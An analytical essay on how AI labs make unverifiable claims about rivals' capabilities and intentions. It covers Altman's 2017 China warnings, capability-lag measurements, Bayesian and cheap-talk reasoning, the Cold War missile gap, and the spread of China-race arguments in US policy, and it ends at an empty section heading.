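# When AI labs cite rivals' progress that outsiders cannot check

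## What labs claim about their rivals and why outsiders cannot check it

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, began warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. The New Yorker reported this in 2026, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it. When the officials asked for a source, Altman said "I've heard things", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*.

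Altman was making a claim about a rival, meaning a statement about another developer's capabilities, timing, intentions or safeguards that the speaker gives as a reason for a decision. Such claims are common among frontier developers, or labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A lab may say, usually without sharing its evidence, that a competitor is close behind, ahead or about to act, and conclude that it must keep a fast schedule, release a model now, relax a safety rule or get help from the government.

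*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) borrows a method from safety engineering that divides an argument into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that links them. A claim made without justification counts as an assumption. Many claims about rivals are assumptions in this sense, and a false one can do damage. In the paper's example from arms control, a state that cannot see into another's weapons programme may assume that the other is cheating and start its own programme.

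Labs also have reasons to say that rivals are far behind, such as reassuring investors or showing that a policy they favour is working. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made both kinds of claim in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6, and that a shortage of chips was holding DeepSeek back. He used both points to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Both may be true, but when a lab cites a rival's strength and its weakness in support of the same conclusion, both claims need checking.

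### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claims are about what a rival can do now. The best evidence is a test of the rival's model, but how the rival released the model determines who can run that test. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it on their own machines. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. A capability gap, or lag, is the time between one developer reaching a measured level of performance and another matching it. By this comparison, the lag was about six months.

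Outsiders know almost nothing about internal models, which a lab has trained and uses but has not released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that even regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, because the information comes out only when a company chooses to release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, says that its own description of such systems is speculative for the same reason. Outsiders can therefore test a lab's claim that a rival's released model is as good as its own, but not a claim that the rival has a better one it hasn't released. They know just as little about the position of the lab making the claim, because public measurements of the gap between labs compare released models. If that lab has a stronger unreleased model, it may know that its lead is larger than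 outsiders think.

A claim about timing is a forecast of when a rival will reach some level of capability. The evidence includes the rival's past pace, the chips it owns or can buy, and the training runs it has under way. Outsiders can estimate some of this. The rival knows more, but even it doesn't know how its next training run will turn out. Clark cites press reports that DeepSeek had to delay a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but speakers define it differently, so people may also disagree about whether a forecast of AGI has come true.

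A six-month gap means that the rival is now where the leader was six months ago. Readers can easily mistake this for a forecast that the rival will catch up in six months, but the leader has kept advancing, and if both continue at the same pace, the rival will never catch up.

A rival's intentions are harder to establish. Published plans, budgets, purchases and leaders' statements are all evidence, but they can conflict. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led effort would require. Yet the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said that they want to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race between the United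 States and China "powerful, yet misleading". Whether China is racing to build AGI depends largely on whether "China" means the state or a few firms. No public document can rule out a secret programme, which only the people running it, and perhaps a foreign intelligence service, would know about.

The remaining claims concern safeguards, the measures a rival takes to stop its models from causing harm. Outsiders can test part of this by giving a model dangerous requests and counting refusals. CAISI did this and found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. CAISI also warned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however strong, so a good score on such a test is only limited evidence that the model won't cause harm.

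The conduct of the company behind the model is less visible. Many labs publish a safety framework, a policy saying which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, none of them Chinese. Anyone can look up whether a company has a framework, but only insiders know whether a company with one follows it, or whether a company without one tests its models in private. Competitors don't know either. Brundage and colleagues say better verification should help answer whether a developer can confirm that its competitors will not "cut corners to gain an advantage".

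### Where private knowledge comes from, and why a lab may keep it private

A lab can know things about a rival that the public does not, for example from the logs of its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its model, Claude. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on some of the stronger model's ability. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, sightings by other firms in the industry. It also reported detecting MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. Only the operator of the service could have observed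 this, and even the operator sees only the requests, not how much the rival's model gained from the answers.

Labs also learn about their rivals through less direct routes. Researchers change employers and remember what their previous lab was training. A large customer may try two suppliers' unreleased products and tell each about the other, and an investor may hear both companies' pitches. Governments may brief labs on foreign programmes, and labs also hear rumours. These sources vary a lot in quality. A new recruit's knowledge is first-hand but soon goes out of date, and what an investor passes on may have started as sales talk. Several sources can also trace back to one person, so a lab may hear the same story three times and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

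Labs have some good reasons to withhold the evidence. Server logs hold customers' data, and a full account of how a lab spots fraudulent accounts would help others evade detection. Publishing the questions from a bioweapons test would give them to the people the testers worry about. A recruit may owe a former employer confidentiality, and a government briefing may be classified. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss what labs should reveal about their own models. They accept several of the labs' worries as legitimate, including that disclosure can give away business secrets, help adversaries evade safeguards, or push competitors to speed up. That last worry fits poorly with public claims about rivals, since announcing that a competitor is close can have the same effect, with or without evidence.

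Labs also cannot simply share information with each other. Brundage and colleagues warn that cooperation between competing labs can raise antitrust problems even when it is meant to make claims verifiable, and that American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for anticompetitive conduct.

These are reasons not to publish the evidence, but they are much weaker reasons not to show it to a regulator or to a trusted third party under a confidentiality agreement, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for sensitive details. A lab with only a rumour can also give the same reasons, so an outsider cannot tell from its silence alone whether it has good evidence or none.

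### Checkable now, later or never

Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They grant that some important claims cannot be verified, and complain that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess. For example, "China is close behind" is too vague until the speaker specifies a measure and a date.

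A claim is checkable now if it concerns something outsiders can already reach, such as a released model or a published policy. Such a check can be quick. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the British and American government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. But the institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. Government institutes can now check a good many claims that hardly anyone else can.

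Even then there may be no single answer. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier overall but only about four months behind in cyber capability. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind in that field, with a somewhat longer lag on extended tasks. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 on those with private questions. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The studies cover different models and dates, so they do not contradict one another, but a lab can cite a measurement to support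 a claim of either four months or ten.

Outsiders can check other claims only later. They can check a forecast once its date arrives, and a statement about a rival's internal model once the rival releases the model, if it ever does. A lawsuit may make old emails public years after the decision they explain. Conditional forecasts are hard to check even then. Clark warned that large-scale exports of one Nvidia chip, the H20, would help China speed up its AI development in 2026 and 2027. Once the government has decided whether to allow the exports, nobody can observe how fast China would have moved under the opposite decision.

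The same difficulty means that some claims can never be checked. A plan that a rival dropped before acting on it may leave no trace. If a programme is secret, the most outsiders can get is often a search that finds nothing. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project Altman had cited. Such a result makes a claim much less likely but does not quite disprove it. The hardest claims to check are about what a rival would have done if the lab had waited. A lab's decision to go ahead often depends on such a claim, "If we don't, they will", but once it has gone ahead, nobody can observe what the rival would have done otherwise.

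### Four questions for every case

The cases from 2015 to 2026 differ widely in speaker, rival and stakes, but for each one we can ask what the lab claimed, what decision the claim supported, what evidence the lab showed, and what came out later.

Answering the first question requires the claim's exact words and date, because claims sound more certain as people repeat them. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may slip "by up to nine months". Someone repeating this in a speech could easily drop the "may" and the "up to" and present the nine months as fact.

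A claim about a rival can be true and still not justify the decision the speaker wants, so the decision has to be assessed separately. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Anthropic used the narrowed American lead to argue for stricter export controls. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited the same model to argue that President Trump had been right to revoke the previous administration's order on AI, as Transformer recounts. Both started from the premise that DeepSeek was close to the American labs, but each needed further beliefs, about chips or about regulation, to reach a policy.

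The evidence labs have offered ranges from bare assertions to figures with a stated method. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in an interview that a DeepSeek model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information about bioweapons. Clark's written answers gave counts for a later version of R1, which refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions on biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The counts support the claim that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker. They also show that Anthropic's own models failed to refuse about half the questions, which readers could not have learned from the interview.

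Evidence that confirms or refutes a lab's claim about a rival may take years to appear. Even then, it may not show whether listeners had good reason to believe the claim when the lab made it, since a rumour can turn out to be true and a careful estimate can turn out to be wrong.

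## How to weigh a claim without seeing the evidence

Officials, investors and voters often have to respond to a lab's claim about a rival long before anyone can check it. Their one piece of evidence is that the lab made the claim. Its value depends on how likely the lab would have been to make the same claim if it were false.

### The statement as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the odds that a claim is true after you hear a statement equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

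In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will match a lab within six months. The lab then announces, "They are close." If the lab would say this 90% of the time when the claim was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. The listener's odds rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of about 39%. If the lab would say it only 10% of the time when the claim was false, the ratio would be 9, the odds would rise to 27:7, and the probability would be about 79%.

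| Lab says "they are close" if true | Lab says it if false | Belief after the lab says it | Belief if the lab doesn't say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |

The statement in the top row gives listeners no information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral, because it is equally likely whatever the truth is and so changes no beliefs. In the middle row, hearing the claim moves the listener's belief by 9 points, but not hearing it moves that belief by 20. So if a lab usually talks up its rivals, listeners should take more notice when it passes up a chance to do so than when it repeats the warning.

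The lab could reach the 60% without lying. Its staff may sincerely believe a bad rumour, or read an ambiguous sign as an alarming one. People who think the race is close are probably also more likely to join a lab that is racing. If a lab often makes the claim when it is false, hearing it gives listeners little reason to change their minds, even if the speaker is honest.

A listener can't look up the 60% either, and has to estimate it from the lab's record and what the lab stands to gain. If a lab wants public money to keep up with a rival but volunteers that the rival is two years behind, the ratio is high. A lab in that position would seldom say so unless it believed it.

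A weak statement also leaves disagreements mostly intact, even when listeners reason correctly from it. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a listener who starts at 5% ends at about 7%, and one who starts at 80% ends at about 86%.

### Why unverifiable talk gets vague

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled how much such talk can convey. In their model, a sender knows some fact, such as how far behind a rival is, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more from the message as the two sides'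 preferences become more alike.

Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain that a sender and receiver with identical interests can share everything they know, but if their interests are exactly opposed, the receiver learns nothing from what the sender says. Labs and their listeners usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, a government and a lab may both want to avoid a disaster, but the lab also wants contracts.

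Broad ranges can stay credible when exact figures don't. If listeners believed exact figures, a lab that wanted its rival to seem a month closer would take a month off every figure. Listeners would learn to add the month back, so the lab would take off two, and soon the figures would be meaningless. With broad categories, the lab can't exaggerate slightly. It has to move from "far behind" to "close", which may make listeners react more strongly than the lab wants.

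Here is a version with invented numbers. A rival's true lag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months. Listeners want to respond to the true lag, the lab wants them to respond as if it were one month shorter, and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. The most informative equilibrium then has three messages:

- "far behind", for lags of 20 to 24 months
- "some way behind", for 12 to 20 months
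- "close", for 0 to 12 months

The boundary between "close" and "some way behind" is at 12 months because a lab whose rival is exactly 12 months behind wants listeners to respond as if the lag were 11 months. If the lab says "close", they assume 6, the middle of that range. If it says "some way behind", they assume 16. Both are five months from what the lab wants, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the lab wants listeners to respond as if the lag were three months shorter than it is, it can usefully send only two messages, one for 18 to 24 months and one for everything below. If it wants them to respond as if the lag were six months shorter, they learn nothing from what it says.

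"Close" is the vaguest of the three messages because the lab is tempted to overuse it. If a lab wanted its rival to look weak, perhaps because it was raising money, "far behind" would be the vaguest instead.

The model assumes that listeners know exactly how biased the lab is, which real listeners don't. It also assumes that lying has no downside for the lab. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case, called cheap talk, at one end of a range, and at the other end the speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Sworn testimony and securities filings fall between the two, because a company can be punished for a false statement in either.

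### What it means when a lab shows nothing

A listener may reason that a lab with good evidence would have shown it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains when that reasoning works. Suppose a seller offers closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but can't label it falsely, because the buyer will count the apples later. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because if it held even three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

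If labs were in this position, a lab that said a rival was close without showing evidence would not deserve to be believed. But the argument holds only if disclosure is free and the listener knows that the speaker has something to disclose. Later economists relaxed each condition, and Smith sets out the two classic models in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a cost. Suppose, for illustration, that printing a label in Grossman's example costs as much as ten apples and that every number of apples is equally likely. A seller with 20 apples nets 10 by labelling the box. Sellers with fewer than 20 do better without a label, so an unlabelled box holds 10 apples on average, and buyers will pay for 10. Buyers still treat a missing label as bad news, but they no longer assume the worst. Labs' legitimate reasons for secrecy act like the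 price of the label, so even a lab with strong evidence may keep quiet.

The other model comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which asks why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast. A manager with bad news can then stay silent, and investors may think he has no news.

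This applies only partly to labs, because a manager with no forecast has done nothing wrong, whereas a lab that says a rival is close and has no evidence has misled people. But for some claims, conclusive evidence doesn't exist. Nobody can prove today how a rival's next training run will turn out, so a lab's failure to prove it shows very little. If a lab says it caught a rival's accounts in its own server logs, it must have those logs for the claim to be true, so refusing to let anyone see them gives more reason for doubt.

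A lab's refusal to share its evidence also counts more heavily against its claim if a regulator has offered to review the evidence in confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all such claims rest on solid evidence. If a lab with solid evidence would publish it only 20% of the time, then a failure to publish lowers the chance that the evidence is solid from 50% to about 44%. Now suppose a regulator offers to look at the evidence in confidence, which removes most of the reasons for secrecy, and a lab with solid evidence would accept 90% of the time. A refusal then lowers the chance from 50% to about 9%.

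### Checks an outsider can make

An outsider can compare what a lab tells different audiences, and OpenAI's statements are unusually well documented. In July 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported an account by OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan of briefings the company gave senior American officials, including members of the National Security Council, before DeepSeek's breakthrough. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. In March 2025, after the breakthrough, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House science office its proposals for national AI policy, and The Decoder quotes its warning that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI later gave investors a more optimistic comparison, with a different rival. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) describes a note that OpenAI sent in April 2026, when both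 companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and Anthropic had just announced a more powerful model called Mythos. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI put its own computing capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, and described Anthropic as short of computing power.

None of these statements contradicts another. The warning to the White House was about China and the overall lead, while the note to investors was about an American company and the supply of electricity and chips. Two statements would contradict each other only if they covered the same rival, the same measure and roughly the same date, and outsiders rarely get such a pair. Still, OpenAI described a threatening rival to officials when it wanted policy and a struggling one to investors when it wanted their confidence. That is what one would expect from a company choosing its facts to suit the audience,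 even if every fact was true.

Anthropic also addresses different audiences. In answers to Congress, Clark stressed that a chip shortage was holding DeepSeek back. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, which American companies must submit before they first sell shares to the public. According to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warned investors that strict rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions move faster, and that distillation could help others launch cheaper products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI.

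Claims in a securities filing deserve more weight than claims in a speech, because investors can sue over false statements. But investors can also sue over dangers the company left out, so companies list even unlikely ones. A filing's warning that rivals may move faster is therefore weak evidence that the company expects them to. A statement that a rival is far behind would be stronger evidence in a filing than in an interview, because the company would be taking a legal risk by making it.

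The direction of a lab's bias depends on its audience. A lab usually gains if rivals look close when it addresses officials deciding on subsidies or regulation, and if they look far behind when it addresses investors, customers and possible recruits. The pattern has exceptions, such as Clark's point to Congress about DeepSeek's chips. A listener who discounts only alarming claims corrects for only one of these biases. Public claims are a little more reliable than private ones because they reach both audiences. OpenAI's investors, for example, could also read its published warning about a narrowing lead.

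One way to weigh a claim is to ask what the lab loses if it is wrong. Grossman's work on warranties suggests how a lab could put something at stake. A car buyer can't inspect how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a confident seller can promise to pay if it does. A lab could similarly tie its decision to a result that everyone can see. For example, it might relax a safety rule because it expects a rival to catch up by June, and commit to restoring the rule if that doesn't happen. Without such a commitment, the lab risks only its reputation, and only if people remember the forecast.

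Listeners can hold a lab to its forecast only if the claim was specific. "Four to six months ahead" has a number and a unit, so officials could compare it with the models that came out afterwards. "Not wide and is narrowing" would fit almost any result. Listeners should also notice whether a lab describes what a rival could do or what it probably will do. "They could match us by spring" may be true of a rival that has the chips but is using them for something else.

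When several labs make the same claim, its weight depends on whether they reached it independently. The listener in the earlier example started at 30% and heard a claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If three labs with that ratio reached their view independently, the listener should multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and end at about 59%. If they all heard it from one investor, the listener should multiply once and stay at about 39%. Outsiders often can't trace the source, but labs that repeat the same unusual figure, or start making the claim in the same week, probably share one.

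### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of them in intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, and the secrets behind that claim have since come out. The intelligence estimates were classified, but the Eisenhower administration and its critics both cited their conclusions in public, according to the CIA's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In December 1957 the estimators thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they were projecting 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the real number at four. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Air Force analysts argued that the rest could hold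 large numbers of missiles. Derek Leebaert, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, adds that the planes had concentrated on test ranges, so even President Eisenhower could not know that the gap was false. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. The Air Force and the Democrats who campaigned on the high estimates had both gained from them, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". But few of the Americans involved seem to have been lying. In a recording in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, blames "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon".

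The episode shows that sincere experts with secret evidence can overestimate a rival by a factor of ten or more, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require a list of all claims of this kind, including those that proved right and those that nobody ever checked. People remember the missile gap because it was wrong, but the American government was right when it announced in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. AI labs also differ from the CIA in ways that could make their estimates less reliable or more so. The CIA consulted some 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959 and recorded formal dissents, with the Air Force often estimating high and the Army often estimating low. No lab is known to review its views of rivals so thoroughly. But a lab can test a rival's released models directly, and the CIA had no such access to Soviet missiles.

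### When a true claim doesn't justify the decision

Even people who accepted the missile gap disagreed about what it meant. Licklider (1970), in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, recounts that Eisenhower's opponents inferred a "deterrence gap", in which one massive Soviet attack could destroy America's strategic forces. Administration officials generally conceded that the Soviet Union would have more missiles but denied that this endangered deterrence. The case for a big build-up depended on the inference from a missile gap to a deterrence gap, so more accurate missile counts alone could not have settled it.

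Labs' arguments have a similar second step, which is partly arithmetic. Hurrying makes sense if the chance that the rival is close, times the loss that hurrying would prevent, is greater than the chance that the rival isn't close, times the harm of hurrying for nothing. Suppose a listener thinks that being overtaken would be nine times as bad as hurrying for nothing. Then hurrying is justified if the listener puts the chance that the rival is close above 10%. The listener in the earlier example already put it at 30%, so the lab's announcement made no difference to the decision. Now suppose that hurrying for nothing is one and a half times as bad as being overtaken, perhaps because the lab would skip safety tests. The threshold becomes 60%, so an announcement would justify hurrying if it moved the listener to 79%, but not if it moved the listener only to 39%. People who disagree about whether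 to hurry may be arguing about these harms even when they appear to be arguing about the rival.

The calculation also assumes that hurrying works, which it may not if the rival speeds up too. In some models of technology races, knowing a rival's progress raises the risk of disaster. A short lag does not always favour speed either, since a lab that is six months ahead could spend three of those months on safety testing and still release first.

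In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what a country would do with its lead. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China. Its success would show China that AGI is possible and give China strong reason to build its own. Unless the United States uses that year to stop China, strike a bargain with it or secure some lasting advantage, it will have gained only a year. Gwern wants people who favour racing to say which of these they intend and why they expect a government to go through with it.

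Gwern's historical example is the Manhattan Project, which the United States started in order to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did. Gwern says the project's leaders should have reconsidered once it became obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious programme, but the work continued. Outsiders can likewise ask a lab that cites a rival what it would do differently if it learned that the rival was two years behind. If the answer is nothing, the lab has some other reason for its decision, and outsiders should ask what it is.

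## Claims that China is racing to build AGI, 2017 to 2026

### The meetings of 2017

In the summer of 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", and he repeated the claim in several later meetings. After one of them, he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but he never did. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes. An official who looked into the supposed project found no evidence of it and concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman replied that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way".

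That reply disputes the wording, but not the meetings or the request for money. If Altman told officials only that Beijing had made AI a national priority, he was right, and he could have shown them the 2017 State Council plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in thinking the claim was false however Altman phrased it. But "Manhattan Project" suggests much more, an urgent state programme with AGI as its goal. If the officials remember the phrase correctly, Altman claimed far more than he could support.

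The New Yorker does not name the officials, so nobody else can ask them what Altman said or how thoroughly one of them investigated. The reporters seem to have been careful. They said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had interviewed more than a hundred people and gone back to Altman repeatedly. They also spent months investigating damaging personal rumours that Altman's rivals were spreading, and rejected them for lack of evidence.

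Later accounts have made the official's finding sound firmer. Transformer attributes the "sales pitch" conclusion to one official, while Kanchwala writes that American intelligence agencies found no evidence. An agency's finding would count for more, because several people would normally have searched and compared their results.

Labs' usual reasons for withholding evidence hardly applied to these meetings. Altman was speaking privately to people whose jobs involved handling secrets, and they could have checked a name or a place against their own sources. He may have owed someone confidentiality, but he could still have said whether he heard the story from a researcher in Beijing or an investor in California. None of this shows that he was lying, since a rumour about a Chinese Manhattan Project could easily have started from the State Council's plan, and he may have believed it.

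Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison to argue for OpenAI since before the company existed, with China as the enemy when the subject was national security and Google when it was business. Kanchwala adds that Altman stressed national competition to government officials, but spoke of danger and international coordination to people worried about safety.

OpenAI's leaders also considered making governments compete to fund the company, an idea known internally as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told The New Yorker that co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which every country had to pay, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was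 not serious, and Clark now works for a competitor, but The New Yorker also cites documents from the time. Like the warning about China, the plan relied on governments' fear of falling behind, in this case behind those that paid. People at OpenAI evidently understood that this fear could raise money. OpenAI eventually raised billions from investors instead, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

### How the claim spread in Washington

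Altman's warning seems to have had little effect on policy, far less than China's published plan. American technology and defence circles noticed the plan at once, according to Transformer, and companies were soon citing China to Congress. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Wang's claim was more specific, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as AI spending.

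Over the following years the same warning supported a wide range of requests, as Transformer's history shows:

| Speaker | What they wanted, citing China | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition | Freedom to develop them |
| Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Military contracts, including one for $249 million |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
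| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | Sales to China |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests | Less regulation of the companies it invests in |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, freer use of copyrighted text | Computing power, customers and training data |

Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite policies, and both said that theirs would help America win. Opponents in a policy fight usually have a reason to attack each other's facts, but nearly everyone in this one could use the claim that China was racing to build AGI, so few had a reason to test it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the result to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

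Politicians have been suspicious of labs' safety warnings for similar reasons. Before he became vice-president, JD Vance questioned whether OpenAI and Meta were calling for regulation because it would benefit them, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Not everyone who believed in the race had a product to sell. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the China analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, describes how in 2021 and 2022 officials shifted from worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general to worrying that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain what Triolo calls "unspecified advantages". In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips.

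The officials argued that China was trying to build AGI and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The second claim was the main reason for urgency, and no discovery about China could confirm it. Under President Trump, several officials dropped that claim. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. The administration still spoke of a race with China, but by Sacks's definition the United States could win it without building AGI.

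In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the passage. The commission was proposing an American programme, whereas Altman had used the term "Manhattan Project" in 2017 for a Chinese programme that an official could not find.

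People in Silicon Valley had discussed an American Manhattan Project for AGI for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how one could work and how it could fail. The essay that did most to popularise the idea was *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. His warning was a forecast about China rather than a report of an existing Chinese programme. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

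The commission's recommendation is not evidence about China either, since a country can decide to race even if no one else is racing. Critics objected that same month, including the journalist Garrison Lovely in an essay titled *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*.

In a March 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI argued that President Trump's policies could ensure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" kept ahead of authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked it in every policy proposal. The letter's warning that America's lead was narrow and shrinking is much easier to check than Altman's 2017 claim, because it concerns capabilities. But a narrow lead doesn't justify every request in the letter. It supports looser copyright rules, for example, only if the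 current rules slow American labs down and Chinese labs don't face similar limits. And because OpenAI gave beating China as a reason for every request, officials could not use that argument to decide which requests mattered most.

Six months later, OpenAI (2025) published figures that anyone can compare with public energy statistics. In a paper on infrastructure, it reported that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none. It also reported that China had added more than eight gigawatts of electricity capacity a week, which over a year comes to about a third of all the capacity in the United States. The figures suggest that China will be able to power a great many data centres. But it also needs electricity for homes and factories, so they are very weak evidence that it is trying to build AGI.

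Altman's more recent public comments have been milder. In 2026 he described Chinese companies as "near the frontier" in some areas and behind American ones in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*.

### The dispute over what China wants

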